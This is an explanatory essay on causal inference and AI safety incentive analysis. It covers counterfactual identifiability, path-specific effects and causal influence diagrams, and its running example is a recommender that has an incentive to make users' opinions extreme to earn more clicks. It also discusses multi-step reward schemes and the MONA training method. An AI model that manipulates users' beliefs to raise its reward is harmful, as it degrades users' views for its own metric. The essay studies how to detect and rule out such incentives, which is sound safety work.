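# Which AI Safety Incentive Properties Depend on Counterfactuals That Cannot Be Identified

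## Causal questions, agent incentives and what experiments can show

Some proposals for safe AI define good behaviour counterfactually, by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. On one definition, a recommender system (the software that picks which post or video a person sees next) manipulates its users if they end up with opinions they would not have formed without it. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings, often compare the state of the world with how it would be had the agent done nothing. An agent trained on such comparisons has incentives that depend on both the actual and the counterfactual outcome.

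Causal inference, the study of cause and effect in statistics and computer science, has results on which of these comparisons data can settle. Observational data can answer some causal questions, and others require an experiment. Some can't be settled by any experiment, because they concern two incompatible courses of events for the same person on the same occasion. If a safety property depends on such a question, testing alone cannot confirm it, although further assumptions may settle the answer and data may still narrow the range of possible answers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety.

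### Structural causal models

In a simple example, a recommender shows a user one post, D, which is either inert (such as a recipe) or polarising (such as an angry political clip). The post affects the user's opinion, O, which is afterwards either moderate (O=0) or extreme (O=1). The post and the opinion both affect whether the user clicks on the post (U=1) or not (U=0). The recommender's reward is U.

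The standard formal description of such a system is a structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model consists of a set of background variables that nobody observes, a set of observed variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the recommender, with N standing for the background or "noise" terms, the functions are:

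D = f_D(N_D)

O = f_O(D, N_O)

U = f_U(D, O, N_U)

All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else, so one can think of a setting of the noise as a particular user on a particular occasion, with N_O and N_U representing all of that user's history and temperament. The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, which here gives D → O, D → U and O → U. The graph contains much less information than the model, since it shows which variables enter each function but not the functions themselves.

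An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Pearl, the computer scientist who developed most of this framework, writes interventions with the do-operator. For example, do(D=polar) means that someone overrides f_D and shows the polarising post regardless of what the recommender would have chosen. Randomised experiments do this physically by choosing the post with a coin flip.

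The opinion that a given user would hold under do(D=polar) is a potential outcome, written O(polar). Each user also has an O(inert). At most one of the two ever occurs, but the model defines both, because we can run the same noise through the equations twice with different posts. We can also put one potential outcome inside another. U(polar, O(inert)) is the click that would follow if the user saw the polarising post while holding the opinion that the inert post would have left them with. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual, and it will matter a good deal because it expresses "clicks, leaving aside any that come from changing the user's mind".

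### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues named the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. For the recommender they look like this:

- Association: how common are extreme opinions among users who saw the polarising post? In symbols, P(O=1 | D=polar).
- Intervention: how common would extreme opinions be if everybody saw the polarising post? This is P(O=1 | do(D=polar)).
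- Counterfactual: of the users who saw the polarising post and now hold extreme opinions, how many would have stayed moderate with the inert post? This is P(O(inert)=0 | D=polar, O=1).

Answers at different levels can support opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs only among the resistant, doctors mostly prescribe a drug to people with hypertension, and the drug helps the resistant but harms everyone else. Of the people who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the people who went untreated and died would have lived had they received the drug. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, though one could not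 infer this from either the raw or the experimental survival rates alone.

Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate that 2% because they had written the model and knew every function in it. They took the evidence (untreated, died), worked out which noise settings were compatible with it, and reran those settings with the treatment switched. In practice, nobody knows the functions that determine a person's opinions, and a platform has only data.

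In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) also distinguishes single-world from cross-world queries, a distinction that cuts across the levels. A single-world query involves outcomes under one set of interventions, such as the chance of an extreme opinion after the polarising post. A cross-world query combines outcomes under contradictory interventions, such as the share of users who would be extreme after one post and moderate after the other. Carey notes that formal definitions of harm and blame are cross-world, as are the path-specific effects discussed below.

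### Adding an agent

Unlike structural causal models, influence diagrams represent choices and goals. Decision analysts developed them from the 1970s onward. The diagrams divide variables into decisions (drawn as rectangles), utilities (diamonds) and everything else. A decision has no function that determines its value until someone supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing. A good policy has high expected utility.

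A causal influence diagram is an influence diagram in which every arrow represents causation, so one can ask about interventions on any variable. Counterfactual questions also require functions and noise terms, and Carey calls a diagram with these additions a structural causal influence model. In the recommender's diagram, D is the decision, U is the utility and O is an ordinary variable between them.

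A numerical example shows how an incentive arises. Suppose experiments find that the share of extreme opinions is 0.1 after the inert post and 0.3 after the polarising one, and that click rates are as follows.

| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Inert post | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Polarising post | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Showing the inert post earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38 clicks per user. Showing the polarising post earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore choose the polarising post. Most users start out moderate, and moderate users slightly prefer the inert post, so the polarising post earns more clicks only because it makes more people extreme and extreme people click on it. The recommender has what is called an instrumental control incentive on opinion, meaning that it raises U by influencing O.

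A designer who dislikes this could ask for several different changes. The recommender could be required not to raise the overall rate of extreme opinions, or not to make individual users extreme, whatever happens to the average. Or it could keep maximising clicks but receive no credit for clicks that come through changed opinions. These requirements sound similar, but they differ considerably in how far they can be checked against data.

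### Identifiability and the causal hierarchy theorem

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) defines a quantity as identifiable within a class of models if the same calculation from the data gives its value in every model of the class. The assumptions determine which models belong to the class. Adding assumptions makes the class smaller, so a quantity that is not identifiable in the larger class may be identifiable in the smaller one.

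Under this definition, a quantity is not identifiable if two models in the class imply the same data but different values for the quantity. A larger sample would not help, because the "data" here are already complete probability distributions, as if from infinitely many users. For questions about experiments, the data are usually assumed to include every distribution that any combination of interventions could produce.

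The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, without further assumptions, even complete knowledge of one level of the causal hierarchy is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a true model, if every model that matches the true one at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional level, controlled experiments could answer every question about what would have happened. But among structural causal models over a given finite set of observed variables (grouping together models that agree at all three levels), those with any collapse form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of having a level that collapses.

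The first half of the proof shows that association never determines intervention, because for any model there is another with the same passive data and different experimental results. The second half, on the step from intervention to counterfactual, takes two settings of the noise that give different values to some potential outcome and swaps those values with a small probability. The swap can be arranged so that every experimental distribution stays the same while the pairing of outcomes within individuals changes. There are exceptions, such as when the relationship between the variables is deterministic, but almost any real dependence between variables leaves room for the swap.

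Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a parallel result with a different notion of smallness. They show that the models in which substantive causal inference is possible without assumptions form a "meager" set, which means a topologically negligible one.

A more powerful learning system cannot get round this, because extra capacity does not supply the missing information. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed this for causal models built out of neural networks. It proved that such networks are expressive enough to reproduce any structural causal model at all three levels, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies to them. For any body of passive data, many networks fit the data perfectly but differ on the effects of interventions, and nothing guarantees that training will produce the right one.

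The theorem shows that, in almost every model, lower-level data leave some higher-level question unanswered if we make no causal assumptions beyond the basic framework. It does not show that any particular question is unanswerable, so whether a given safety property can be identified has to be worked out case by case. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that further assumptions are logically necessary for such inferences, and they spend the second half of their chapter on causal graphs as a way of stating them.

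### Two models that fit every experiment

With two possible posts and two possible opinions, a user's opinion can depend on the post in only four ways. An "always" user ends up extreme whichever post they see. A "follows" user becomes extreme only after the polarising post. A "contrarian" user becomes extreme only after the inert post, perhaps because the polarising post repels them from a view they were drifting towards. A "never" user stays moderate after either post. Each type groups the values of the noise term N_O that produce the same responses to the two posts.

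In experiments, the rate of extreme opinions is 0.1 after the inert post and 0.3 after the polarising post. Here are two populations that produce those rates.

| User type | Opinion after inert post | Opinion after polarising post | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | extreme | extreme | 0.1 | 0 |
| Follows | moderate | extreme | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Contrarian | extreme | moderate | 0 | 0.1 |
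| Never | moderate | moderate | 0.7 | 0.6 |

After the inert post, 10% of users are extreme in both models. They are the "always" users in Model 1 and the contrarians in Model 2. After the polarising post, 30% are extreme in both models. They are the "always" and "follows" users in Model 1 and only the "follows" users in Model 2. Suppose clicks depend on post and opinion in the same way in both models, with noise independent of user type, and a coin flip chooses the post when nobody intervenes. Then both models predict the same results for every possible experiment on D, O and U, and the same passive data.

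The two models differ in how the polarising post affects people. It makes 20% of users extreme in Model 1 and 30% in Model 2. The share of users whose opinion depends on the post, in either direction, is 20% in Model 1 and 40% in Model 2. Among users who saw the post in a randomised trial and ended up extreme, the post was the cause for two thirds in Model 1 and for all of them in Model 2.

Model 2 is Model 1 after a swap of the kind used in the proof of the hierarchy theorem. The "always" users exchange reactions to the polarising post with an equal number of "never" users, so these "always" users become contrarians and the "never" users become followers. The totals after each post stay the same.

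It is possible to say exactly how much the experiments leave open. Write a for the share of "always" users. The experimental rates then force the other three shares:

follows = 0.3 − a

contrarian = 0.1 − a

never = 0.6 + a

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.1, and nothing else constrains it. The share turned extreme by the polarising post, 0.3 − a, lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The share changed either way, 0.4 − 2a, lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Model 1 has a = 0.1 and Model 2 has a = 0, so the two models give the endpoints of both ranges, and mixtures of them give every value in between.

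With general rates p after the inert post and q after the polarising one, the same reasoning gives:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ always ≤ min(p, q)

max(0, q − p) ≤ turned extreme by the polarising post ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

|q − p| ≤ changed either way ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

These are the tightest bounds the two rates allow, because every value of a in the permitted range occurs in some possible population with those rates. Balke and Pearl developed general methods for computing such bounds in the 1990s.

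The ranges can be very wide. When p = q = 0.5, the average effect of the post is zero, but the post could change nobody, everybody or any share in between. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with the same numbers, in which a randomised trial finds that half the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. One patient took the treatment and died. In one model consistent with the trial, the treatment has no effect on anyone, so the probability that this patient would have lived without it is 0. In another, the treatment saves the half who would have died without it and kills the other half, so the probability is 1. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses a similar pair of models in its general proof, with a noise term that takes three equally likely values. The two models give identical experimental results, but every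 individual's outcome depends on the cause in one model and only a third of individuals' outcomes do in the other.

The designer of the recommender can therefore use experiments to check a rule about the overall rate of extreme opinions, since the polarising post raises that rate by 0.2 in both models. To check a rule about how many individual users the post turns, the designer also needs an assumption. If we knew that there were no contrarians, *a* would have to be 0.1, leaving only Model 1. But the experiments are equally compatible with no contrarians and with one user in ten being a contrarian, so support for that assumption must come from elsewhere.

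### Counterfactuals that experiments do settle

It would be wrong to conclude that everything at the counterfactual level is out of reach. Suppose that a platform normally picks posts by looking at users' histories and shows the polarising post to half of them, and that 0.4 of those users hold extreme opinions. What would have happened to the other half, who saw the inert post, had they seen the polarising one? No experiment can go back and show it to them. But a separate randomised trial gives the rate of extreme opinions if everyone sees the polarising post, 0.3, and that rate is an average over the two halves:

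0.3 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × x

So x = 0.2. Shpitser and Pearl point out that this algebra works for any cause with two values, whatever the causal graph. With three kinds of post, the equation has two unknowns, so the answer is identifiable only if the graph has a suitable structure.

Their main contribution is a procedure that takes a causal graph and a counterfactual question and either returns a formula in terms of experimental results or fails. They prove that when it fails, no such formula exists. Roughly, it fails when a question sets the same cause to two conflicting values for variables that share unobserved noise. The simplest case is the question of what share of users the post turned extreme. This question sets D to inert for one copy of the user's opinion and to polarising for another, and both copies depend on the same N_O.

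In linear systems, every counterfactual is identifiable from experiments. This result hardly helps when a variable is binary, such as whether a user is extreme.

### Effects along some paths and not others

The designer's remaining option was to stop the recommender from earning credit for clicks that come through changed opinions. The natural tool is a decomposition of effects that Robins and Greenland introduced and that Pearl later renamed. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, give the definitions, which for the recommender come to this:

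natural direct effect = E[U(polar, O(inert))] − E[U(inert, O(inert))]

natural indirect effect = E[U(polar, O(polar))] − E[U(polar, O(inert))]

The direct effect is the change in clicks from switching the post while each user keeps the opinion they would have had after seeing the inert post. The indirect effect is the further change from letting opinions respond to the switch. The two add up to the total effect, which is 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07 in the example.

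A simpler notion, the controlled direct effect, holds every user's opinion at one chosen value. Switching to the polarising post would reduce clicks by 0.1 per user if all users were moderate, and increase them by 0.6 per user if all were extreme. Experiments could measure both figures if anyone could set opinions at will, but neither figure describes the actual mix of users. Avin and colleagues note that a controlled indirect effect cannot be defined in a corresponding way, because it is unclear at what values to hold the other variables.

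The trouble with the natural effects is the term U(polar, O(inert)). No experiment produces it directly, since a user who has seen the polarising post has the opinion that the polarising post left. What rescues it is an independence assumption. If the noise behind opinions has nothing to do with the noise behind clicks, one can take the distribution of opinions from the inert arm of a trial and the click rates from the polarising arm, and combine them:

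P(U(polar, O(inert)) = 1) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

Steen and Vansteelandt call the general version of this calculation the mediation formula. It gives a direct effect of 0.35 − 0.38 = −0.03 and an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. A recommender that gets no credit for the opinion path would therefore prefer the inert post, which is the reversal the designer wanted.

Models 1 and 2 both give 0.35 because they differ in how O(inert) and O(polar) are paired within each user, and the calculation uses only O(inert). So a cross-world quantity can have the same value in models in which different users changed.

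Natural effects are special cases of path-specific effects, which count only a chosen set of the causal paths from D to U. To calculate a path-specific effect, we work through the model's equations using the new value of D along the counted paths and the old value along the others. Steen and Vansteelandt show why researchers want such effects with the example of the Job Search Intervention Study, in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The researchers believed that the workshops reduced depression partly by helping people find jobs and partly by raising their confidence, and wanted to know how much each route contributed.

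Avin and colleagues found that this works unless some variable affected by the action feeds both a counted path and an ignored path. They call such a variable a recanting witness, because one path requires the value it would take if the action had happened and the other requires the value it would take if the action had not.

Suppose we change the recommender example so that the polarising post makes some users angry, and anger both pushes them towards extreme opinions and makes them click. The designer wants to ignore effects through opinion, so the path from post to anger to clicks counts, but the path from post to anger to opinion to clicks does not. To calculate the effect that counts, we have to set anger to the value it would have after the polarising post where it affects clicks directly, and to the value it would have after the inert post where it affects opinion. The answer now depends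 on how those two values pair up within each user, which experiments do not determine.

Suppose 10% of users would be angry after the inert post and 30% after the polarising one, and let the types in the table above now describe anger. Suppose also that angry users become extreme, calm users do not, and a user clicks if angry or extreme. The designer's quantity is then the share of users who would be angry after at least one of the two posts, which is 30% in Model 1 and 40% in Model 2. Again, no experiment can distinguish the two models. Avin and colleagues prove the general result with nearly the same construction.

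Their example concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if painkiller use stayed at what it would have been without AZT. This effect is identifiable because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, and the question excludes that path. Experiments cannot answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly, which the question includes, and through antibiotics, which it excludes.

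In a model with independent noise terms and no hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. Hidden variables can make an effect unidentifiable even when no single observed variable is a recanting witness. For example, the natural direct effect is not identifiable if a user's unrecorded mood that day affects both their opinion and their clicking. Shpitser extended the criterion to this case by checking whether any group of variables connected through hidden causes, which he called a district, receives conflicting values of the action.

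### Independent noise is also an assumption

In the identifiable cases, much depends on the assumption of "independent noise terms". For the recommender, this implies that whether a user would click on the polarising post, given some opinion, is independent of the opinion the same user would have had after the inert post. This is a cross-world claim, meaning that it concerns two courses of events at once. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can verify it, and that researchers often assume it without noticing because it is built into the structural equations. *Single-world* models, an alternative that goes back to Robins, require only independences that experiments could in principle check. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) redefines mediation to avoid cross-world quantities altogether, and its results stay closely tied to those of the nested definitions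 except where there is a recanting witness.

The assumption can determine which post the recommender shows. A variant of Model 1 could keep the same user types and all the click rates for the inert post, but let reactions to the polarising post vary with type.

| User type | Share | Clicks on polarising post if extreme | Clicks on polarising post if moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
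| Follows | 0.2 | 70% | 45% |
| Never | 0.7 | 80% | 30% |
| All users | 1.0 | 80% | 30% |

The bottom row matches the original click rates, and so do the results of showing the polarising post without setting the opinion. The "always" and "follows" users become extreme and have a combined click rate of 80%, while the "never" users stay moderate and click 30% of the time. Every experiment that sets the post, the opinion or both gives the same results as before.

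We can now compute clicks on the polarising post with each user's opinion held where the inert post would have left it. The "always" users are extreme and contribute 0.10, the "follows" users are moderate and contribute 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the "never" users contribute 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.40, whereas the mediation formula gave 0.35. The inert post still earns 0.38, so in this population the polarising post earns more even when clicks gained through opinion do not count. A designer who relied on the formula would have expected the recommender to choose the inert post.

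## The view that a causal diagram is enough

The difficulties above arise when someone tries to estimate the size of a counterfactual effect. Often a designer only needs to know that the effect is zero. If a recommender's reward does not depend on users' opinions, even indirectly, the recommender has no incentive to change them. We can be sure of this without knowing how any user would have reacted to a different post.

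Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg, most of them at DeepMind, built a research programme on this idea. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines several kinds of incentive and gives a test for each that uses only the causal influence diagram. It proves that the tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. A test is sound if, when it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if, when it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has it, so no sound test based on the diagram alone could rule out more incentives.

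This suits engineers. They choose what an agent observes and what goes into its reward, so they know much of the diagram before they collect any data.

### Observations worth having

The second standard example in this literature is a grade predictor. A university wants to predict its applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In the imagined cohort, race affects which high school a person attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's utility is its accuracy.

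Write V* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. An observation X is material if the agent does worse without it:

V*(without the arrow X → D) < V*(with the arrow X → D)

The test for materiality relies on d-separation, a standard rule for reading independence off a graph. Given a set Z of known variables, a path between two variables is blocked if it contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C with B in Z. It is also blocked if it contains a collider A → B ← C where neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z. When Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. An observation can be material only if some path from it to a utility that the decision affects is unblocked given the decision and the other observations. Observations that meet this condition are called requisite.

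High school is requisite because it carries information about the grade through education. Gender is not requisite, because the school and the prediction together block every path from gender to accuracy.

Value of information extends the idea to variables the agent does not see. We add an arrow from X to the decision and ask whether X would then be material. This is possible only if X is not downstream of the decision. In Carey's example, a player scores 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first raises the best expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

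### Changes that alter the decision

A predictor can depend on a variable that it never observes. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to X if there is some intervention do(X=x) and some setting ε of the noise for which the decision changes:

D(x)(ε) ≠ D(ε)

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision D from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the diagram's "minimal reduction". A response incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path from X to D remains. The soundness proof relies on there always being an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If X cannot affect those observations, that policy makes the same decision whatever happens to X.

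Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. We'd like an agent to respond to its shutdown button, but we may not want a predictor to respond to race. Kusner and colleagues had already proposed a definition of the second requirement. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if changing the attribute would leave the distribution of decisions unchanged:

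P(D(a′) = d | observations, A = a) = P(D = d | observations, A = a)

This must hold for every decision d, every pair of attribute values, and every set of observations that can occur. Everitt and colleagues prove that A has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A. If some optimal policy never responds to A, that policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may still randomise, and its random choices may differ when A changes, but the set of decisions it might take cannot change. Always picking the first decision in that set, in some fixed order, gives an optimal policy that does not respond to A.

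The test gives different results for race and gender in the grade predictor example. Both are ancestors of the prediction, so a badly made predictor could be unfair with respect to either. But only race has a path to the prediction in the minimal reduction, through high school, so only unfairness by race can be necessary for accuracy. Withholding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race, but may make the predictions less accurate. It also gives race value of information, because a predictor without the school could predict better if it had access to the applicant's race.

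If there is no response incentive on gender, the only guarantee is that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. Other optimal policies may respond to gender without losing accuracy, and the diagram does not determine which optimal policy training will find.

### Variables worth influencing

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with X following g]

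Here π ranges over policies, and g ranges over new functions for X that take the same inputs as the original function. The test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to U. In the running example, a recommender that could set opinions directly would make everyone extreme, show the polarising post and raise its click rate from 0.45 to 0.8.

The programme's first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), used value of control to define what an agent is incentivised to influence, and called this an "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this includes things the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a recommender would have one on the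 opinions users held before they opened the app.

Their replacement, later called the instrumental control incentive, takes account of what the decision can do. Let X(d) be the value that X would take under decision d, and U(X(d)) the utility if X took that value while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a set of observations that can occur and an alternative decision d for which

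E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

In an Alignment Forum introduction to the programme, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. If the two copies could be built, a trial could set each one separately and measure the incentive, much as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* makes questions about mediation testable in future trials.

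The recommender's optimal decision is to show the polarising post, which earns 0.45. Under the previous section's independence assumption, the polarising post would earn 0.35 if opinions were as the inert post would have left them. These two values differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

This incentive is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from D through X to U. A fuller version of the recommender's diagram has separate nodes for users' original and influenced opinions. The influenced opinions have both value of control and a control incentive. The original opinions have only value of control, because no arrow leads to them from the choice of post.

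### Why the control test works

If no directed path goes from D through X to U, then either no directed path goes from D to X or none goes from X to U, because otherwise the two paths would join into one.

If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X. For every noise setting ε, X(d)(ε) = X(ε), so "setting X to the value it would have had under d" means leaving it alone. If no path leads from X to U, then X may respond to the decision, but changes in X never reach the utility. In both cases

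U(X(d))(ε) = U(ε) for every ε

and two quantities that are equal for every user on every occasion have the same average.

To show completeness, suppose a diagram has such a path and each variable on it copies the one before, with D equal to 0 or 1. The optimal decision is D=1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under D=0 makes every later variable on the path 0, so the utility falls to 0.

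The soundness argument doesn't depend on how a user's reactions to two posts are paired, which experiments do not determine. The difference between the two expectations is zero in every model in the class, so it is identifiable in the sense defined earlier. This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the diagram is itself a causal assumption.

The argument also needs fewer assumptions than the definitions around it. It holds for any policy, so even a half-trained recommender cannot gain clicks by influencing users' opinions. It also doesn't require the noise terms to be independent. If a hidden mood influenced both a user's opinions and their clicks, the equality would still hold for each ε.

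Carey extends the test to agents that make several decisions, where the incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. An agent opening a lock with the combination 9–9 has an incentive to control the second digit if it entered the first correctly, but not if it entered an 8. However, if the test finds no path when we treat all the other decisions as ordinary variables, the agent has no incentive at that decision, regardless of its policy at the others.

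*MONA* (2025) uses the criterion in this way to analyse a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, no path leads from an action through later states to the reward for that action, so the agent has no control incentive on those states, which the paper proves in a few lines. Without such a proof, a designer worried about schemes whose reward comes many steps later would have to estimate what each action might cause.

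### The definitions on the causal hierarchy

| Concept | The diagram leaves it possible when there is | What the definition compares | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | an open path from the observation to utility, given D and the other observations | best attainable utility with and without the observation | intervention |
| Value of information | the same, after adding an arrow X → D | best attainable utility with and without seeing X | intervention |
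| Value of control | a directed path X → U in the minimal reduction | best attainable utility with and without control of X | intervention |
| Response incentive | a directed path X → D in the minimal reduction | decisions with and without a change to X, for the same noise | counterfactual |
| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path D → X → U | average utility and the average of a nested counterfactual | counterfactual |

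The first three definitions compare the values of policies, and one can in principle find a policy's value by running it. The models in the 2019 paper contain only conditional probabilities, not structural functions, so they cannot express a counterfactual about an individual. The later papers moved the theory from interventions to counterfactuals by distinguishing what an agent can influence from what it would merely like to influence.

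For response incentives, this can make even the yes-or-no answer impossible to determine. In a simplified example, a predictor sees only an applicant's school, which completely determines the grade, so the only optimal policy is to predict the grade from the school. There are two equally common racial groups and two schools, and half of each group attends each school. In one possible population, nobody's school depends on their race. In another, everybody would have attended the other school had their race been different. Because half of each group attends each school in both populations, the data and the results of every experiment are identical, even for an imaginary experiment that assigned race at random. But the predictor is counterfactually fair to everyone in the first population and to no one in the second.

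The two populations differ only in how outcomes are paired within individuals. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments can't determine this pairing whenever one variable directly affects another. Experiments can't show that nobody's decision would change, but they can sometimes establish that a response exists, because if an intervention on X changes how often the predictor makes some decision, it must change the decision for somebody.

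### Measuring a control incentive

The instrumental control incentive is easier to handle because its definition compares two averages. One is the average utility of a policy, which an experiment can measure. The other is the average of a nested counterfactual, which would have to be either observed directly or calculated. Pearl points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) that observing such a quantity directly would mean testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment.

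For the recommender, let d* be the optimal post and d the other one. Then

E[U(d*, O(d))]

= Σ P(O(d) = o) × E[U(d*, o) | O(d) = o]

= Σ P(O(d) = o) × E[U(d*, o)]

= Σ P(O = o | D = d) × E[U | D = d*, O = o]

where each sum runs over the possible opinions o. The second line splits users into groups by the opinion they would have after post d. The third drops the condition O(d) = o, which requires the cross-world independence assumption of the previous section. The last line replaces potential outcomes with quantities found in data. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists what this last step requires: after adjusting for recorded characteristics, there must be no common cause of post and opinion, of post and clicks, or of opinion and clicks. If the recommender observes something about the user before choosing, the whole calculation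 applies separately to each set of observations.

The result is the mediation formula, which gave 0.35 above. In this example, the incentive exists even without the cross-world assumption. The nested quantity counts clicks on the polarising post from two groups. Users who would be extreme after the inert post make up a tenth of the population, so they contribute at most 0.1. The others click only if they would click while moderate, and only 0.3 of all users would, so they contribute at most 0.3. The total is at most 0.4, which is below 0.45. The variant population at the end of the previous section reaches exactly 0.4, so experiments that set both post and opinion establish that the incentive is worth at least 0.05 clicks per user, but its exact size depends on the assumption.

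The formula fails when there is a recanting witness. For natural effects, according to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), that means a common cause of opinion and clicks that the post itself affects, such as anger in the earlier example:

post → anger → opinion → clicks

anger → clicks

With the numbers used there, the polarising post is optimal and earns 0.30. To test for a control incentive on opinion, we keep the anger that the polarising post causes but give users the opinions they would have had after seeing the inert post. The result, calculated earlier, is 0.30 in Model 1 and 0.40 in Model 2. So there is a control incentive on opinion in Model 2 but not in Model 1, although every possible experiment gives the same results in both.

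All diagrams of this shape have this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out five nested counterfactuals for a treatment, an intermediate variable, a mediator and an outcome. Under the usual assumptions, four of them are identifiable. The fifth is not, and it is the one that a control incentive on the mediator requires. Nobody could build the two copies of the decision here either, because a post that changes opinions by making people angry also changes the way angry people click.

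*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a narrower effect, which runs directly from treatment to mediator to outcome, with the intermediate variable held throughout at the value it would have without treatment. Because this definition uses only one value of that variable, the effect can be identified if researchers observe the variable and cross-world independence holds. But in the anger example this effect is zero in both models, because posts change opinions only by making people angry. A designer who switched to it would leave out all of the influence in question.

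### Carey's concession

Carey acknowledges much of this in the closing chapter of the thesis. The three kinds of incentive that the thesis introduces (response incentives, instrumental control incentives, and a third kind that concerns side effects) all involve cross-world queries. Carey thinks this may not matter much when someone uses the diagram to decide whether an incentive is possible. But measuring an incentive's strength would require estimating the cross-world quantity, and Carey concludes that researchers will need either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

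For instrumental control incentives, the concession is broader than necessary. Carey describes the relevant query as the joint distribution of U(X(d)) and U, from which we could calculate how many individual users' clicks change. That number differs between Models 1 and 2 of the original recommender, but the definition only needs the average of each quantity, and the averages are 0.35 and 0.45 in both models. Wherever the mediation formula applies, the size of a control incentive is no harder to identify than any other natural indirect effect. Identifying it still requires an independence assumption that no experiment can verify, but not the full joint distribution.

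In another respect, the concession understates the problem by treating it as one of measuring an incentive's strength. A response incentive exists in only one of the two school populations, and a control incentive exists in only one of the two versions of the anger example. Unless the diagram rules an incentive out, the designer may be unable to tell whether it exists, even with unlimited experiments.

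### From a possible incentive to an actual one

Finding a path in the diagram does not tell a designer which post the recommender will show. Suppose, in the original recommender example, that the polarising post raises the share of extreme users from 0.1 to 0.1 + δ, with the same click rates as before. It then earns 0.35 + 0.5δ, against 0.38 for the inert post. The recommender shows the inert post if δ is below 0.06 and the polarising post if δ is above 0.06, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

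The formal definition is nearly as undiscriminating. If δ is one in a million, the recommender shows the inert post and still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the opinions that the polarising post produces would reduce its clicks by 0.2 per million users. In this case the recommender benefits very slightly from keeping people moderate. A designer who knows only that the incentive is present therefore cannot tell whether it is large enough to affect behaviour, or whether it pushes users towards extremism or away from it. Carey also notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

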